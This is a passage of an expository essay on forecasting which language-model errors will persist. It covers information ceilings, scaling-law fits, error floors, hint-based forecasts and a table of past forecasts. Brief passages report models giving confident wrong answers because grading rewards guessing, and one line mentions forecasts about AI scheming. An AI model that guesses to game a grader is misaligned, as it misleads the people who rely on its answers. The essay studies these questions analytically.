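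R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target output without the prompt, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty given the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the difference between them. No model can exceed R*, because processing the prompt can't add information about the target output.

Majumdar then splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a document or a user's preferences. The subjective gap comes from matters with no settled answer, such as taste, and Majumdar considers it permanent.

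Suppose someone wants an invitation, and the target is one of 16 equally likely designs, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. The prompt narrows the choice to four designs, which removes 2 of the 4 bits, so R* is 0.5. The user's past orders would narrow it to two, which removes 1 more bit, so the resolvable gap is 0.25. The choice between those two depends on the user's mood, so the last bit is the subjective gap, also 0.25. Better information could therefore raise the ceiling to 0.75 but no higher.

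This ceiling is not an accuracy, since the same R* can correspond to different accuracies. In the example, the best guess from the prompt alone is right 25% of the time. If instead half of all prompts determined the design and the other half left all 16 open, the average remaining uncertainty would still be 2 bits and R* would still be 0.5, but the best guess would be right 53% of the time. Always replying "I don't know" scores zero, the same as answering at random, so the measure also gives no credit for honest abstention.

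The ceiling also doesn't account for computing time. For a long encrypted message that only one key turns into readable text, R* is close to 1, although no feasible model could get near it. Search can raise the ceiling by adding to the prompt, while a calculator can only help a model get closer to it.

The "permanent" part may not consist of errors at all. Majumdar acknowledges that many programs can meet the same specification, and gives code a ceiling of 1 by counting programs that do the same job as equivalent. If any good story likewise counted as a correct response to a request for a story, much of the subjective gap in creative writing would disappear too.

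As evidence that tasks have different ceilings, Majumdar compares the best scores on 29 benchmarks. If the top five scores on a benchmark are close together, this suggests that progress on it has stalled. The stalled mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had stalled well below the maximum. Two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, had also stalled below it. These results fit the theory, but they could also be explained by faulty answer keys or by graders who rarely give full marks for writing. The comparison doesn't estimate R* for any benchmark.

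Majumdar also derives a minimum failure rate for long outputs, stating that an output of L tokens fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−εL) if the error rate per token is at most ε. This can't be right as printed, because a model that never errs meets the condition and never fails. The formula needs an error rate of at least ε. With that correction, it repeats the compounding-error argument, including the assumption that nothing corrects a mistake.

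## How well persistent failures can be forecast

Proofs and fitted floors describe what a system can achieve under fixed conditions. A forecast about future systems needs a further assumption. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Given certain inputs, a certain training objective and a certain test, an error has a floor above zero.
2. Future systems will have the same inputs, objective and test.
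3. Future systems will therefore still make the error, at least as often as the floor.

The forecast follows from its premises, so it can be wrong only if one of them is. An error floor is fairly secure when it comes from a proof, like the one about unseen birthdays, and much less secure when it comes from a fitted curve. The assumption that conditions will stay the same is about what developers and users will do, so no theorem about models can support it.

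### When the conditions change

Extrapolating from models that answer from memory would have predicted far worse results for a small model than it achieves with web search. In March 2025, GPT-4o with search answered 90% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 88%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents*. *OpenAI pushes AI agent capabilities with new developer API* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored 63% without search. GPT-4o with search still failed on one question in ten, but nobody has shown that this error rate can't fall further.

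Written reasoning changes how much computing a model does before it answers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fits separate curves for accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K with and without written reasoning. It expresses a model's ability as the training compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. The table gives the accuracy the two curves imply.

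| Training compute, in Llama 2 equivalents | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 2% | 7% | 18% | 40% |
| With written reasoning | 3% | 19% | 64% | 93% |

Reasoning makes almost no difference for the weakest models, so a researcher who tested only those would have had little reason to measure error rates both with and without it. At 10^24 operations, a forecast based on direct answers would have put the error rate at 82%, but reasoning lowers it to 36%. Reasoning also fixed the letter-counting error that had persisted in a model with 600 billion parameters.

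Training a model to abstain changes its training objective. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that all but three of the models on its new factual test were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. About a year later, Artificial Analysis listed this rate as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

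The firm revised its questions in the meantime, but that explains only a small part of the drop. Someone who relied on the argument's second premise in 2025 to predict that leading models would keep guessing would have been wrong about Google's models and, so far, roughly right about Anthropic's.

Some conditions are much harder to change. No developer can give a model a birthday that nobody wrote down, next week's lottery numbers, or a feasible way to break secure encryption without the key. Forecasts based on these limits are safe but narrow. They imply that a model can't reliably give the right answer, but they don't predict whether it will guess or admit that it doesn't know.

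### From compute to loss to task error

Most errors have no proof behind their floor, so forecasters extrapolate from smaller models. The usual method has two steps, because loss follows a regular curve and scores on tasks often don't. Gadre and colleagues set it out clearly. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they first predict loss from training compute, C:

L = E + λC^(−η)

Here E is the floor on loss, and λ and η are constants fitted to small models. They then predict the average error rate on a set of tasks from the loss:

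error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate that models approach when they predict text very poorly, while k and γ determine how fast errors fall as loss decreases. Putting the loss predicted from compute into this formula gives a forecast of task error.

Any doubt about E, the loss at unlimited scale, carries over into the forecast. With invented constants of ε = 0.9, k = 4.5 and γ = 1, a loss of 2.53 gives an error rate of 54%, and a loss of 2.13 gives 37%. The three estimates of E from the Chinchilla data, 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89, imply final error rates of 7%, 17% and 22%. With these constants, a difference of only 0.2 in E triples the share of questions that a model would always get wrong.

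The loss step works well in practice. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.7%, using experiments that took about 300 times less compute. Their forecasts of its average error on 17 tasks missed by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94%, depending on the training text, so the often-quoted 0.05% is their best result. For a smaller model trained on far more text than usual, the forecast missed by 3.6%.

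Their forecasts were much worse for individual tasks, which are what we need to forecast to know which failures will persist. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, the forecast missed by 80% for one training dataset and 82% for another. These are relative misses, so an 82% miss could mean predicting a 55% error rate for a model whose actual rate is 30%. Forecasts of the average across tasks probably do better because misses in opposite directions cancel out.

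Predicting task error from loss also requires larger models than predicting loss from compute. When the researchers left their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the loss-to-error fit, the prediction error for the 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. With that model included, the loss-to-error fit took about 11 times as much compute as the compute-to-loss fit.

Ruan and colleagues used models that others had released instead of training their own. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families and found that three underlying measures of ability explained about 97% of the variation. Within each family, the most important measure rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute.

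They then fitted curves to the weaker models and predicted how the stronger ones would do on four tasks where performance is known to improve suddenly. The table compares the typical error of these predictions, in percentage points, with that of predictions based on training compute alone. Each figure is the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from measures of ability |
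|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The same approach predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents, with a typical error of about 1.5 points. Its use as a forecast is limited because it needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks. It can predict what a model of a given general ability will get wrong, but not when such a model will exist or how a new training method will change the pattern of errors.

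A newer system, described in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), can also save a lot of testing, but it too works only on models that have already been built. It predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models using only data from earlier models and a few scores from each new one. With five known scores, its predictions came within 4.83 points of the true values, and with ten, within 2.57.

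### Small changes that alter a trend

Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks followed a simple trend. They also showed that the choice of text used to measure loss can change a forecast, even though it has no effect on the models or their answers.

Researchers compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to scores on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to reach much better scores at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. A developer using these curves to choose training data could reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments, depending on that text.

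Lourie and colleagues attribute this unreliability to current practice and expect that better techniques may reduce it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. So some tasks that follow no simple formula are still partly predictable.

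Poor tuning can also hide a trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared scaling laws fitted after trying different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, at each model size. No law was visible with four settings per size. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Forecasters rely on small models, which are the most sensitive to these settings.

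### Two forecasts from the same four error rates

Even a perfectly regular trend can be too little to determine an error's floor, the rate below which it will not fall with scale. Suppose four models, each ten times the scale of the one before, make an error on 40.0%, 29.6%, 22.2% and 17.0% of questions. One forecaster assumes the error has no floor, and another assumes a floor of 5%. Each subtracts the assumed floor from the four rates, takes logarithms and fits a straight line to the results.

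If the error has no floor, it falls by about 25% for every tenfold increase in scale. If it has a floor of 5%, the part above the floor falls by about 30%.

| Scale | Measured error | Fit with no floor | Fit with a floor of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
| 10× | 29.6% | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| 100× | 22.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| 1,000× | 17.0% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| 10,000× | | 12.7% | 13.4% |
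| 1 million× | | 7.2% | 9.1% |
| 1 billion× | | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Unlimited | | 0% | 5.0% |

Over the range of the data, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 points from chance, so the results can't show which curve is right. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of questions, and even then a slight change in the mix of questions from one model to the next could make the wrong curve fit better.

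Whether the fitted curve has a floor hardly affects the forecast for the next model, at 10,000 times the starting scale. At a billion times, the curve with a floor predicts more than double the error of the curve without one. The curves differ even more on how much scale it takes to reach a target error. The error falls to 8% at about 400,000 times the starting scale on the curve with no floor, and at about 8 million times on the curve with one. Only the curve with no floor ever reaches 5%, at about 18 million times the starting scale.

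Leaving out the floor made one real forecast far too optimistic. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted scaling laws to the five smallest Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and compared the predictions with the performance of larger models. The law without a floor predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor reduced the average prediction error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6% for models trained on one version of the text, and from 22% to 10% for those trained on a version without duplicates. The researchers could check which curve was better because the larger models already existed, which isn't possible when forecasting beyond the largest existing model.

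### How far extrapolation reached in 2026

Forecasts of loss have stayed accurate over large increases in compute when researchers kept the rest of the training method fixed. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle physics data and then trained five larger ones, with up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit. All five had losses within 1% of the prediction. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) did the same for a language model with eight times the compute, and both its loss and its average score on a set of tasks matched the predicted curves.

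Performance is hardest to forecast on tasks where every small model scores close to zero, because the scores show no trend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) produces a trend by making each question easier. Two of its methods give the model part of a worked solution, either just the beginning or the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence which token comes next.

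Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, even in models that could solve almost nothing without one. Without a hint, models in the Delphi series scored near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution shown as a hint, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve to accuracy across all model sizes and hint levels, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no hint.

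When the method was used with a stronger model, a curve fitted to models with at most 10^20 operations predicted the accuracy of one with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 100 times more compute to the standard fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

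Across several model families and benchmarks, using hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons leave out cases in which every model already scored above zero, so the 21-point figure probably overstates the usual error of standard forecasts. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to build hints from, so hints may not be available for failures that no existing system or person can fix.

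Forecasts also have to allow for changes in training methods over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of post-trained open models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

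On four benchmarks, mainly tests of knowledge and reasoning, the boundary was stable. The share of later models above it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the boundary kept rising, so later models made fewer errors than earlier ones with the same pretraining compute. A forecast based only on compute would have overestimated their errors. The boundary for following instructions also moved, though less.

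The other four boundaries stayed stable, but this is only modest evidence for long-range forecasting. Most of the periods lasted only three months, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested the boundary only at amounts of compute already present in the earlier data. They also found that post-training had little effect on scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but a large effect on mathematics and instruction following. Developers were improving post-training quickly, which may explain why the boundaries for mathematics and instruction following moved.

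### How dated forecasts turned out

Checking old predictions tests the whole argument behind them, including the assumptions about what developers would do, but many predictions are too vague to score. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern, says that when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, most observers, Gwern included, were surprised that such a large increase in size had not brought diminishing returns. The essay's opening attributes the expectation of diminishing returns only to "many", and doesn't say how soon progress should have slowed or on what measure.

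Lukas Finnveden made a much more precise forecast, also in 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, using the GPT-3 paper's results for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden plotted scores in 11 categories of tasks against loss, fitted S-shaped curves to most of them, and used an early scaling law from OpenAI to convert loss into compute. The main reason to trust the forecast was that progress had been fairly steady across very different tasks.

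Finnveden expected close-to-optimal scores to require at least 1,000 times more compute, and thought that scaling up the same kind of model would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to a million times more. Better methods might reduce that by about a factor of ten. Finnveden also noted exceptions. Performance on arithmetic and unscrambling words had shown no progress in small models before improving suddenly, and performance on ANLI, a set of reasoning questions written to fool language models, had barely begun to rise.

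Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (April 2022) checked the curves against Google's PaLM, which had about eight times the training compute of GPT-3. PaLM's average was almost exactly on the trend. Its results were also on the trends for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, but they were above the trend for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, and below the trends for completing passages, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering factual questions.

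Finnveden attached little importance to the match. The task weights were arbitrary, and two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the trend, so it had arguably fallen short. The Chinchilla results had also just shown that following the scaling law behind the compute estimates was not the best way to train a model. In 2023, after the trend had been refitted to include PaLM, GPT-4's average on four of the benchmarks was again on trend, but the model did better than expected on science questions and worse on two of the other benchmarks.

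The table lists this forecast with five others. Each has a date, a stated reason and a later published result that bears on it. Some are forecasts of lasting failure and others of improvement. There are only six and they are not a random sample, so counting the successes would mean little. The Artificial Analysis entry is an explanation that implies a forecast.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Stated reason | Outcome |
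|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 2020 | Average scores will keep rising along an S-shaped curve | Steady progress across GPT-3 sizes | April 2022: average on trend, several categories off it |
| Yann LeCun, 2023 | Models that write one token at a time are unsuited to long outputs | Errors multiply and stay in the text | 2025: GPT-5 adds over 2,000 numbers in one turn; November 2026: models complete week-long tasks |
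| McKenzie and colleagues, 2023 | Failures caused by distractors or misleading examples may disappear with scale | A capable enough model will recognise the real task | 2025: leading models mostly near-perfect on misleading examples, less consistent on distractors |
| Ruan and colleagues, May 2024 | Scores on "emergent" tasks will follow curves fitted to weaker models | A few general abilities explain most scores | September 2024: predictions held up well on 20 newer models |
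| Artificial Analysis, November 2025 | Models will keep guessing while tests reward it | A wrong answer costs nothing | Autumn 2026: guessing rare in two Google models, still common in several rivals |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026 | Better models will forecast worse only where growth accelerates and may suddenly reverse | They follow the accelerating trend too far | 2026: found for measles, not for influenza |

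LeCun was right that errors compound, but improvements in accuracy and reasoning overturned the other assumptions behind his conclusion within about two years.

McKenzie and colleagues had an easier job than it appears from the table because they had already seen some of GPT-4's results, so the 2025 outcome mostly confirmed what they knew. Ruan and colleagues faced a fairer test because they published their formulas before the new models came out, although they still needed those models' scores on other benchmarks. Merrill and colleagues also made their prediction in advance, but they checked it themselves in the same paper.

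The evidence on whether grading causes models to guess is hard to interpret. Within a year after Artificial Analysis introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers, Google had greatly reduced its models' guessing, as one would expect if grading were the cause. But Google's rivals faced the same test and changed much less, and nobody has shown that the test influenced Google's decision.

Other forecasts have not yet been confirmed or refuted. They include the predictions that advanced systems' failures will resemble industrial accidents more than scheming, and that image classifiers' accuracy under attack will not exceed about 90%.

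### Causes, trends and lists of failures

A list of current failures is probably the weakest basis for forecasting which ones will persist. The Inverse Scaling Prize identified 11 tasks on which performance fell as models grew. The simplest prediction was that these trends would continue, but only four did with PaLM. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on only 2.2% of its attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*, although every question had been failed by at least one earlier model.

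Both lists exaggerate how quickly failures disappear. Researchers chose the items because models did badly on them, and some of those failures were chance errors that would not have recurred anyway. Still, anyone who uses such a list as a forecast selects failures in the same way. The few questions that GPT-6.2 Astra missed almost every time are more likely to be persistent failures than the hundreds that some model once got wrong.

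Forecasts from trends have been most accurate for averages, over modest increases in scale and with similar training methods. Finnveden's forecast of the average was accurate even though about half the category forecasts were not. Gadre and colleagues likewise predicted a 17-task average far better than any single task. A trend can therefore give a good estimate of how many errors a future model will make on a familiar test, but a poor estimate of which ones.

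Forecasts that state a cause have not clearly been more accurate than those that don't. LeCun and Merrill and colleagues both gave causes, and their forecasts had opposite results. But knowing the proposed cause helps a forecaster identify what would make the forecast fail. If models make an error because they lack a fact, search should remove it. If they guess because training rewards guessing, a different reward should make them guess less. A forecaster who has only a fitted error floor of 5% cannot tell which new product or training method will make it obsolete.
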